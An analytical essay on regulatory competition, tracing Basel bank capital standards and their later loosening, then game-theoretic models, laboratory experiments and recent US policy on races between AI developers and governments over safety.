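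Some Japanese officials may even have welcomed the pressure. In 1986 the Ministry of Finance asked banks to hold capital of at least 4% of their assets, without counting unrealised gains. By September 1987 none of the 13 large city banks met this standard, and the ministry had no power to punish them. An international agreement strengthened the ministry's position. But Blom reports that the ministry did not think its banks needed more capital. Most European governments wanted better-capitalised banks, according to the historian Alexis Drach.

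The two readings are compatible, because a standard can benefit everyone even if it exists only because two countries made a threat to protect their own banks. The case is good evidence that competing governments can agree on a minimum standard, but these governments agreed when two of them controlled something the other countries' banks needed.

### A standard that banks could get round

Basel I set the same capital requirement for loans to nearly all companies. A bank needed as much capital to lend to a heavily indebted start-up as to a corporation with the top credit rating, and the start-up paid more interest. Oatley points out that this encouraged banks to choose the riskier borrowers in each category.

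They could also sell their safest loans to investors, a process called securitisation. Suppose a bank has $8 of capital and $100 of company loans, half of them safe and half risky. If it sells the safe loans for $50 and lends the money to other risky companies, its capital ratio is still 8%, but all of its loans are now risky. By March 1998 the ten largest US bank holding companies had around $200 billion of securitised non-mortgage loans outstanding, equal to more than a quarter of their risk-weighted assets.

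The Basel Committee responded with Basel II, which it published in 2004 after almost six years of work. Basel II let large banks use their own models, if their supervisors approved them, to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A formula turned these estimates into a capital requirement. Rating borrowers as safer reduced the capital a bank needed, so banks had a reason to be optimistic.

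Blom attributes this approach largely to international banks' access to the committee, particularly through their lobby group, the Institute of International Finance. Participants who doubted the models were reluctant to say so. The banks did not get everything they wanted, since the committee also made them hold capital against operational risks such as fraud, despite fierce opposition.

The models also made the standard much harder to check. Herring notes that the essentials of Basel I fitted on a postcard. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England found that a large bank might need more than 200 million calculations to work out its required capital under Basel II, and two banks could get different answers for the same loan.

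Basel II did not create the thin capital that left banks weak before the crisis. European banks adopted it only in 2007 and 2008, and the large American banks had not yet adopted it when the crisis began. Most of these banks had become thinly capitalised under Basel I, which the committee had amended in 1996 to let banks use their own models for trading risks. Mario Draghi, later president of the European Central Bank, called Basel II's shortcomings "one of the major factors of the crisis", as Jeric recalls in *Managing risks, preventing crises*, but the dates make that hard to accept in full. Basel II would probably have made matters worse if it had come earlier.

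The bigger problem was that the common minimum was too low. RBS could meet the legal minimum for total capital even though it fell far short of later standards. Romano warned of this danger in common rules, and mistakes in international rules are also slow to correct. While the Basel II talks were under way, Oatley reported that Germany had delayed the proposals to protect an advantage that Basel I gave its banks.

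### Higher minimums after 2008

The Basel Committee agreed on a third accord in 2010 and completed it in 2017. Basel III changed the standard in several ways:

- Better capital. Under the old rules a bank could get by with common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, of as little as 2% of its risk-weighted assets. The new minimum is 4.5%, with a buffer of another 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer can stay open but has to limit dividends and bonuses until it has rebuilt it. The largest international banks must hold more still.
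- A leverage ratio. Banks must hold tier 1 capital of at least 3% of all their assets and similar commitments, with no risk weights, so a bank cannot lower this requirement by rating its loans as safe.
- A floor under the models. A bank's own models can reduce its risk-weighted assets to no less than 72.5% of what the standard formula gives. If the formula gives 100 and the bank's model gives 50, the bank must use 72.5. At a capital ratio of 10%, it needs 7.25 of capital instead of 5.
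- Liquidity. A bank must have enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. If it would lose 30 in that time, it needs at least 30 of such assets. A second rule requires more stable funding over the longer term.

National supervisors enforce these standards because the committee has no power to. According to the committee's own monitoring, the common equity of large international banks rose from about 7% of risk-weighted assets in 2011 to about 13% in 2021. This is the largest measured change in a safety margin in the banking evidence. Some of the increase would have happened without Basel III, because investors had become warier of thinly capitalized banks and several governments ran their own demanding stress tests.

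More capital does not always protect a bank from a run. Credit Suisse reported a common equity ratio of 14.1% at the end of 2022, but less than three months later the Swiss authorities had to arrange its rescue after customers withdrew their money.

### Checking that countries comply

The committee had always relied on members to apply its standards faithfully. In 2012 it began publishing reviews in which officials from other countries compare a member's rules with the Basel text and grade them. By 2016 it had reviewed every member's capital rules. The BIS, which houses the committee, says in its *History of the Basel Committee* that many members made their rules more consistent with the standards during the reviews.

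The reviews carry no penalty, and Herring describes the committee's powers as limited mainly to persuasion and "name and shame". In December 2014 the reviewers graded the EU's capital rules "materially non-compliant", the second-worst of four grades, partly because the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives with ordinary companies. The EU kept the exemption despite the grade.

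A review of this kind also concentrates on written rules, so it might miss thin supervision like that of RBS.

A supervisory college brings together supervisors from all the main countries in which a particular bank operates to share information and discuss the bank's risks. The home supervisor usually chairs it. Supervisors had improvised a college for the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had grown in the gaps between countries' supervision and collapsed in 1991. Neither the bank's home supervisors nor its host supervisors would take the lead, and Herring judges that the college "proved entirely inadequate". In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a larger group of economies, called for colleges for all major international banks.

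Most colleges can only advise. EU law goes further by requiring the supervisors of a cross-border bank to try to reach joint decisions on its capital, and by letting the European Banking Authority settle some disputes. The effect of colleges is hard to judge because their successes would mostly be problems that never became public. They are likely to be weakest when a bank is in trouble, since supervisors fear that bad news will leak or that a foreign colleague will act on it. In the 1990s, when a trader at the New York branch of Daiwa, a Japanese bank, confessed to 11 years of unauthorised deals, the Japanese authorities waited two months before telling the Americans.

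The United States also removed one way for its banks to shop for a regulator. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, which closed in 2011. The OCC began supervising federal thrifts, the FDIC began supervising state thrifts, and the Federal Reserve began supervising the companies that owned them. A national bank can therefore no longer get a different federal supervisor by becoming a federal thrift, as Countrywide's bank did in 2007. But banks can still choose between national and state charters, and the OCC still depends on fees.

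Unlike most reforms, this one allowed a fairly clean test, because it gave thrifts a new supervisor they had not asked for. The economists João Granja and Christian Leuz found that supervision of the former OTS thrifts became stricter, and that the thrifts' lending to small businesses rose by roughly 10%. They suggest that the new supervisors corrected poor management and lending practices. This adds to the evidence from examiner rotation that tougher supervision need not reduce lending.

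### The pressure to loosen again

Objections to the post-crisis rules go beyond their effect on bankers' profits. Herring, who generally favours international cooperation, says that compliance costs have risen "by orders of magnitude" since Basel I, and doubts that Basel II made the system any safer. Basel III added requirements without removing the old complexity. If the rules make bank loans too expensive, borrowers may turn to lenders outside the banking system, whom supervisors watch less closely. Banks would then have a larger safety margin, but it would protect a smaller share of lending.

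Banks make a more self-interested version of this argument. In *Basel Under Siege*, Christie observes that European and American banks each say strict rules will put them behind the other. She compares them to estate agents, who always think it is a good time to buy or sell a house.

Britain has gone furthest in writing the concern into law. The FSA only had to take competitiveness into account, but since 2023 its successors have had a formal objective to support the international competitiveness and growth of the British economy. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, warned beforehand that when regulators had tried this before, "it didn't end well for anyone". In a June 2022 Financial Times article quoting Bailey, the economist John Kay argued that helping firms compete within a market is different from helping a country's industry win business from abroad, and that regulators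 can do the second mainly by having laxer rules or enforcing them less rigorously.

The new objective is limited in a way the old light touch was not, because it ranks below the regulators' main objectives. For the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, the main objective is the safety of firms. Thanassoulis, in his article for Warwick Business School, recommends this kind of ranking because it lets regulators set measurable targets for stability and check whether growth is crowding it out. He considers a truly global standard unrealistic.

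The objective soon affected policy. In January 2025 the PRA postponed the remaining Basel III rules by a year, to January 2027, citing uncertainty about when the United States would adopt them, along with competitiveness and growth. That June the European Commission postponed its new rules on trading risks for a second time, also to January 2027, so that European banks would not face them before their rivals did. American regulators had proposed their version in 2023. It would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%, but after intense lobbying they dropped it and began work on a milder one.

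These delays are the most direct evidence in banking that rivals follow one another, the third link in the chain. The British and European authorities said openly that they were waiting because of what another government might do. But the British delay reduced protection only slightly, because the existing rules stayed in force in the meantime and the PRA had estimated that the postponed rules would raise major British banks' tier 1 requirements by less than 1%.

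Regulators have also reduced some requirements that were already in force. In November 2025 American agencies relaxed an additional leverage ratio for the largest banking groups, effective April 2026. By their estimate, the change cut the tier 1 capital required of the groups' banking subsidiaries by about $210 billion, or more than a quarter, but cut the requirement for the groups as a whole by less than 2%. The agencies said the old rule had discouraged banks from trading US government bonds, which carry little risk of default.

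In December 2025 the Bank of England lowered its benchmark for how much tier 1 capital the British banking system needs, from 14% of risk-weighted assets to 13%. It said that banks' assets had become less risky on average and that regulators now measured the risks better. Neither reason depends on what other countries do, though a regulator required to promote growth may find such reasons easier to accept.

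## Models and laboratory experiments on racing

The Bank of England lowered its capital benchmark in 2025. It may have been thinking of foreign competitors, or it may simply have believed the reasons it gave. Real decisions often have several motives, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Researchers can use a formal model that leaves out most of these motives to work out what competition would do by itself, but the answer depends on their assumptions.

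### A race between two firms

Suppose two firms compete for a prize worth 100, such as the leading position in a new market. Each firm can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time, but each fast firm adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that destroys the prize.

If both firms are careful, each can expect 50. If only one is fast, the prize has an 80% chance of surviving. The fast firm can then expect 80% of 80, or 64, and the careful one 20% of 80, or 16. If both are fast, the prize has a 60% chance of surviving and each can expect 30.

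| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful firm expects | 50 | 16 |
| A fast firm expects | 64 | 30 |

Each firm gets 14 more by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore go fast and get 30 each, although they would have got 50 each if both had gone slowly. Radaelli used this game, the prisoner's dilemma, to describe a race to the bottom.

When one firm speeds up against a careful rival, it gains 30 from better odds and loses 16 from the risk of disaster. The rival loses 30 from worse odds and another 4 from a risk it did not create. That loss of 4 is the hazard externality, the part of the danger created by one firm's speed that falls on others. It is small because the example includes only the two firms. If a disaster also caused the public a loss of 1,000, each fast firm would impose an expected loss of 200 on the public, and the firms' own payoffs would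 not change.

A penalty above 14 for going fast ends the race. With a penalty of 15, a firm facing a careful rival gets 49 if it goes fast and 50 if it is careful. If the rival is fast, the firm gets 15 by going fast and 16 by being careful. If the government waives the penalty, the race starts again.

Suppose the firms are in different countries and only one government waives the penalty. Its firm goes fast and expects 64. The other firm still faces the penalty, so it stays careful and expects 16. Its government can raise that to 30 by waiving the penalty too. One country's waiver therefore gives the other a reason to follow, even though no firm has relocated or threatened to. Once both governments have waived the penalty, both firms are worse off than when both penalties were in force.

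A larger hazard would stop the race even without a penalty. If each fast firm added 40 percentage points to the chance of disaster, a firm facing a careful rival would get 48 by going fast and 50 by being careful. Against a fast rival, it would get 10 by going fast and 12 by being careful. Being careful becomes the better choice when each fast firm adds more than 37.5 points. Firms that fully understand the danger may therefore still race if it is moderate.

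This restraint disappears if the firm does not bear the losses from a disaster. A firm that would keep its winnings even after a disaster, perhaps because the government would rescue it, gains 30 by going fast, so the penalty has to be above 30. Banks that expect taxpayers to cover their losses are in a similar position.

### Competing bank regulators

*Competition Among Regulators* (Marquez and Dell'Ariccia, 2001) models a race in which the players are also regulators. Each regulator cares about the stability and efficiency of its banking system and about its banks' profits. A regulator that cuts capital requirements lets its banks lend more cheaply and take business from foreign banks. It gives no weight to the harm this does abroad, so competing regulators set lower standards than a single regulator for all the countries would.

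Banks in this model only need to compete for the same customers, as American and Japanese banks did in the 1980s. They do not need to relocate, unlike banks in the model by Cañón Salazar and colleagues.

The published version, *Competition among regulators and credit market integration* (Dell'Ariccia and Marquez, 2006), also covers when countries would accept a common regulator. If the regulator has to apply the same standard everywhere, each country loses the freedom to set one that suits its own conditions, so similar countries are more likely to agree. All of them will prefer a common standard only if it is higher than the strictest one any of them would have set alone.

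Basel I fits the first of these predictions quite well, since it began with an agreement between the United States and Britain. It probably did not meet the condition for unanimous support, because the negotiators chose a capital requirement that most banks could already meet. That may be why the agreement also needed the threat to shut foreign banks out of New York and London. But the comparison is only rough, because Basel I set a minimum and let stricter countries keep their own rules.

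The race to the top that Houben summarised comes from a different assumption about banks. Haufler and Maier (2016), in *Regulatory competition in capital standards with selection effects among banks*, noted that several countries had set capital standards above Basel III, which models of a race to the bottom could not explain. In their model, banks differ in quality, and stricter requirements improve the mix of banks in a country. Theory alone therefore cannot settle whether competition lowers bank standards, because the answer depends on whether strict rules mainly raise costs or mainly keep out weak banks.

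### Why AI developers might skimp on safety

An early model of an AI race came from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the model works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of skill, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum.
2. Each team picks a safety level between 0 and 1.
3. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with skill of 1.2 and safety of 0.5 scores 0.7, so it loses to a less skilled team with skill of 1.0 and safety of 0.2.
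4. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster.

All the teams have the same level of "enmity", which measures how much they mind losing to each other. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each one chooses this safety level, up to a limit of 1:

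safety = maximum skill ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

With a maximum skill of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster with five teams to 20%.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about skill levels. For two teams with the same maximum skill and full enmity, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any skill levels, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both levels. A leader that knows the exact size of its lead chooses only as much safety as that lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

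Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can make the race safer when each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a lot. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

More recent work also links danger to the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good.

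Dziuda explained in an article by the University of Chicago's policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn of disaster and ask for regulation while still investing billions. Their requests could be sincere and still partly self-interested, because a common rule would free them from a race they would rather not run.

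The model gives less support to limits on computing power, a popular proposal for slowing AI. Extra resources always bring AGI closer, and they also raise the risk when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm spends some of them on safety, so a limit on computing power could increase the risk.

### When regulation of a race helps or harms

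Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when a race needs regulation. Players in their model copy strategies that have worked well for others, with occasional mistakes and experiments, rather than calculating the best move. Some always follow safety rules, some never do, and others start by following them and then copy their rival's last move. Unsafe players develop faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

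If the race is short and the final prize is large, the results depend on the risk of a setback and on how much faster unsafe development is. At 1.5 times the safe speed, there are three zones:

- When the risk is below 33%, unsafe development pays better for the group as well as for each player. Regulation would reduce their welfare.
- Between 33% and 78%, everyone would do better if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour spreads. Regulation helps.
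- Above 78%, players choose safety anyway and regulation changes nothing.

The lower threshold comes from comparing a group in which everyone is safe with one in which everyone is unsafe. The unsafe group reaches the prize 1.5 times as fast but keeps it only if there is no setback. If the risk of a setback is 33%, the unsafe group keeps the prize about two-thirds of the time. Two-thirds of 1.5 is 1, so the two groups do equally well.

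The threshold is higher because players gain at each other's expense. An unsafe player gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, before allowing for setbacks. A safe player gets half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. Averaged over the two kinds of rival, unsafe play brings three times as much as safe play, so only a much larger risk will discourage it.

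The earlier example has no zone in which the firms do best by racing, because speed there affects who wins the prize but not how soon it is won. Whether AI falls in that zone depends partly on the value of getting its benefits early.

Han and colleagues' warning against regulation applies only if most of the harm stays inside the industry. They measure welfare by the players' average payoff, and their results still hold when the players share one another's setbacks. A 30% risk of disaster might be acceptable to companies that stand to win the prize, but not to people who would suffer the harm without any share of the gains.

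Safe players do better in long races. They mostly take over when the final prize is so distant that ordinary income along the way matters more. But here too the group would gain from taking more risks under some conditions, chiefly when the risk of setbacks is low.

### Slowing down without a regulator

Companies that can watch each other and change speed may be able to slow down together without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose a speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises steadily whatever the firms do. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold, but once the more advanced firm goes above it, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

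The outcome depends on how the hazard of racing compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Here g is how fast safety advances relative to the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them. The lower cutoff is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow to the pace of safety, and the upper cutoff is the profit growth a firm gives up by slowing alone. If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

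Below the lower cutoff, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace when they are tied, because each would gain by racing. Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is not an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never did. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can last. Both firms prefer pacing, but each will race if it expects the other to.

Slowing alone can cost a firm very little. In one example from the middle range, a firm with a slight lead gets 0.3448 (on a scale based on its current profit) by racing at once. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival never stops racing, it gets 0.3396, which is 1.5% less. A company that cares only about profit would still race.

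Faster safety research lets firms pace under a wider range of conditions, because they give up less growth by waiting for it. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. But a firm already far above the threshold may keep racing because it would lose too much by waiting.

Pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. When Fudenberg and Koh let firms develop models internally before rivals can see them, a longer delay lets a firm that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough.

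This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. But their teams choose a safety level once and cannot respond to what they learn, so they can use the information only to cut safety and stay ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can punish a cheat by racing, but only if they can see the cheating. Real AI companies release models repeatedly and can react to each other, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the better guide to whether transparency helps. It may still be too optimistic, since it has only two firms and a third could disrupt their arrangement.

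### How much faster would racing companies go?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the value of all three.

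| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff, so in this model they would all gain from having it. They discount future value by 0.25% a month, so waiting 51 extra months reduces it by about 12%, but raises their chance of surviving the period from 25% to 94%. The model leaves out the companies' income from customers during the takeoff and the public's benefits from better AI, both of which might change the best speed.

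#### Why the companies race

Gan measures the value of delay by how much an extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of danger. Under the common rule, companies accept another month if it reduces this total by at least 0.25%. A racing company demands 8.3%, made up of:

- 0.25% because it prefers to receive its payoff sooner.
- 0.50% for the hazard externality, since it counts only a third of the danger it adds.
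- 7.5% for the contest, since arriving earlier improves its chance of winning the prize.

The contest's share of the extra risk, which looks overwhelming in this list, depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction under a common rule. If Gan removes the hazard externality first, the chance falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the reduction. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%. The two forces reinforce each other because a company that counts a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to any gain from speed.

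Even the 7.5% rests on an assumption rather than a measurement of real competition. Gan assumed that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability research. The other two forces were far too weak to produce that figure, so Gan set the strength of the contest to make up the difference.

The main danger figure, a 75% chance of catastrophe, is also an assumption. It and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it by 21 percentage points rather than 69, and the contest's average share falls to 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed 50%. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophe were between 5% and 10%, but those estimates did not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the figure for one should be higher.

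The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than its size. In this kind of model, companies that face a shared danger and compete for a prize go faster than they would if they chose their pace together, but the figures of 18 and 69 months are not forecasts.

#### One company's restraint and the White House Accord

If one company alone drops to the common rule's 0.06%, the other two slow only from 50% to 35%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a rule for all three would bring. UChicago Harris reported a more hopeful result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which a credible commitment by one firm leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals' responses depend on the size of the prize, and they respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize is small relative to the rest of a company's value.

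Gan also applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

The accord could still reduce the danger. If audits led every company to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. The improvement would not be larger because racing companies would put all their remaining computing power into capability research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%. If the audits instead made safety research more productive, the companies would again race faster, which would cancel 26% to 34% of the gain.

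A fall of 21 points is substantial, so the conclusion about speed does not mean the accord is useless. Gan also acknowledges that the model does not measure how well the monitoring would work.

Gan also claims that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold, but this result depends heavily on how the model limits companies' choices. Each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so none can offer to stay slow for as long as the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can make that kind of offer, and it sometimes works. A pledge that rivals could check, and abandon if someone broke it, would have a better chance than Gan's result implies.

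Gan's other way to slow the race is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But in practice publication takes time, companies would keep some work secret, and foreign rivals could read the findings too.

### When competition improves safety

Competition can also make companies spend more on safety if accidents cost them money. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) considers several firms that build products on one provider's language model. For example, competing travel agencies might use the model for a chatbot, which could give a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The mistake would damage the agency's reputation or lead to a fine.

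An agency that trains its chatbot to make fewer such mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from the others. Each agency therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the agencies' combined profits. Competition for customers favours the safer firm here, rather than the faster one as in the earlier example.

The provider has a weaker incentive to invest in safety because it recovers in fees only part of the benefit its safety work brings to all the agencies, so it may invest too little. In the model, a minimum safety standard raises investment, but a strict one reduces profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

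Tsoy deliberately leaves catastrophic risks out of the model. It covers frequent, fairly small failures whose costs fall on the firm that sells the product, and it assumes that safety training does not make the product less useful. Neither assumption fits a rare disaster that mostly harms people outside the firm. A company could therefore compete to make its chatbot polite and reliable while spending less time looking for catastrophic dangers, and public evidence that the chatbot had improved would not rule out such a cut.

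### An AI race in the laboratory

All these models make assumptions about how people respond to a race. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested this with 338 participants matched in pairs. In each round, a participant chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

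Participants who won or tied faced a risk of a setback proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, someone who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

The data supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Participants were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured separately, did not predict their choices.

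The clearest other pattern was that people responded to their rival. In the fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When participants and their rivals had both just chosen safe development, participants chose unsafe development more often the further behind they were. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just chosen unsafe development, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers also chose these tests after seeing that their main predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm the result.

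Every participant had a rival, so the experiment could not show whether competition itself made people less careful. The setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, so the experiment had no hazard externality. The result on copying is still experimental evidence for the third link in the chain, that rivals follow, but it comes from individuals in a game who had no colleagues, customers or regulators to restrain them.

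### Does calling it a race change behaviour?

In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race if they expect their rivals to race. Anything that changes those expectations, including what people call the situation, might therefore affect whether they race.

Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Some were told it was called the Wall Street Game and others the Community Game, though the rules and payoffs were the same. About a third of the first group cooperated in the first round, compared with about two-thirds of the second. The researchers ran a similar experiment with Israeli pilots, whose instructors predicted how they would behave. The name affected cooperation far more than the instructors expected, and the players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

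A game's name seems to affect how people play mainly by changing what they expect of each other. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold et al., 2023) discusses an experiment in which a game was called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. The name made a difference when both players moved at once, but not when one moved after seeing the other's choice. If the word "community" simply made people kinder, it should have made a difference in both cases. The paper also reports that Dreber and colleagues found no effect of names in dictator games, where one person decides how much to give another and need not guess what the other will do.

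A competitive name does not always make people selfish. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), players who took turns in a repeated game contributed more when it was called the Wall Street Game. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about each other. A large effect in one experiment is therefore a poor guide to the direction or size of the effect in another.

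A competitive profession may also change how its members behave. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results, with $20 for each winning toss. Half had first answered questions about their jobs, and the rest about everyday matters. Honest reports would have averaged about 50% wins. Those asked about everyday matters reported 51.6%, and those asked about their jobs reported 58.2%, which suggests that thinking about banking made some employees less honest.

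In 2019 Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo repeated the test with bankers in other parts of the world and did not find the effect. The original result may reflect the culture of one or a few banks, or may be partly due to chance. It is weak evidence about bankers in general and even weaker evidence about AI companies.

Names should matter less to company boards and governments than to these players. Boards and governments decide in groups, often over months, with advisers and detailed information about the people on the other side. A director who already knows how a rival behaves has less need to take a cue from a word like "race".

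The cue could matter more when rivals cannot see each other's actions, as with unreleased AI models. According to *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, Eiser and Bhavnani found in 1974 that people cooperated more in a game described as "international negotiations" than in one described as "economic bargaining". A minister who calls AI a race may similarly lead other governments to expect less restraint, but a game with small stakes cannot show how large that effect would be.

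## Governments offering lighter AI rules as an advantage

In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri recounts that the American government was also pressing its allies to regulate less. British ministers had spoken similarly about banking twenty years earlier, when the FSA's supervision of large banks was in fact thin. Laws and orders on AI show how far governments acted on what they said, and those in the United States changed direction in mid-2026.

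### What Washington removed and what it tried to remove

On his first day in office, in January 2025, President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order. The order had required developers of powerful AI systems to run safety tests and share the results with the government before release, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Trump's officials called this requirement "unnecessarily burdensome". Three days later Trump signed a second order, which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The plan called for finding and removing regulations that hinder American leadership in AI.

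The revocation of Biden's order is the plainest AI example of the claim's first link, because a government that promised speed immediately dropped a safety requirement. The loss of protection was probably modest, though. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic*, which is very critical of Trump, calls the order the most substantial federal attempt to regulate AI but concedes that its impact was limited.

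There was then little federal AI regulation left to remove, so the administration turned to the states. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an order signed that December, Trump wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". A president cannot repeal a state law, so he relied on pressure:

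- A new task force at the Justice Department would challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws, and states on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money.
- Other agencies would consider withholding grants from states that passed such laws, unless the states promised not to enforce them.
- The federal communications and trade regulators would look for grounds to override some state requirements.

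None of this replaced the state laws with a federal safety standard. The Heinrich Böll Foundation points out that Trump set deadlines for acting against the state laws but none for the national framework that was supposed to replace them.

The White House (2026) framework, released in March, asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. It also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules. National security agencies would acquire enough technical skill to understand frontier models and would plan for the dangers in consultation with developers. States could not require companies to test models before release, and the recommendations gave no federal agency the power to do so.

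This was still a proposal in July. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, in May 2025, but it did not become law. The relief the administration offered from state rules therefore depended on courts and Congress, and most of it had not yet taken effect. Some of its effect may be invisible, because a state legislator who expects a lawsuit or a loss of funds may never introduce a bill.

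### The pre-release review order

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI company, announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in software. The Treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it. In May the government announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI would let it assess their models before release, and officials were drafting an order to create a general process for such assessments.

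Fortune (2026) reported that Trump's draft AI order would let companies voluntarily submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release, and that at least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were in favour. Trump was due to sign it alongside technology executives on 21 May. He cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand, after a last-minute campaign led by Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

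Twelve days later he signed a revised version without a ceremony. The process in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's hacking abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
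3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

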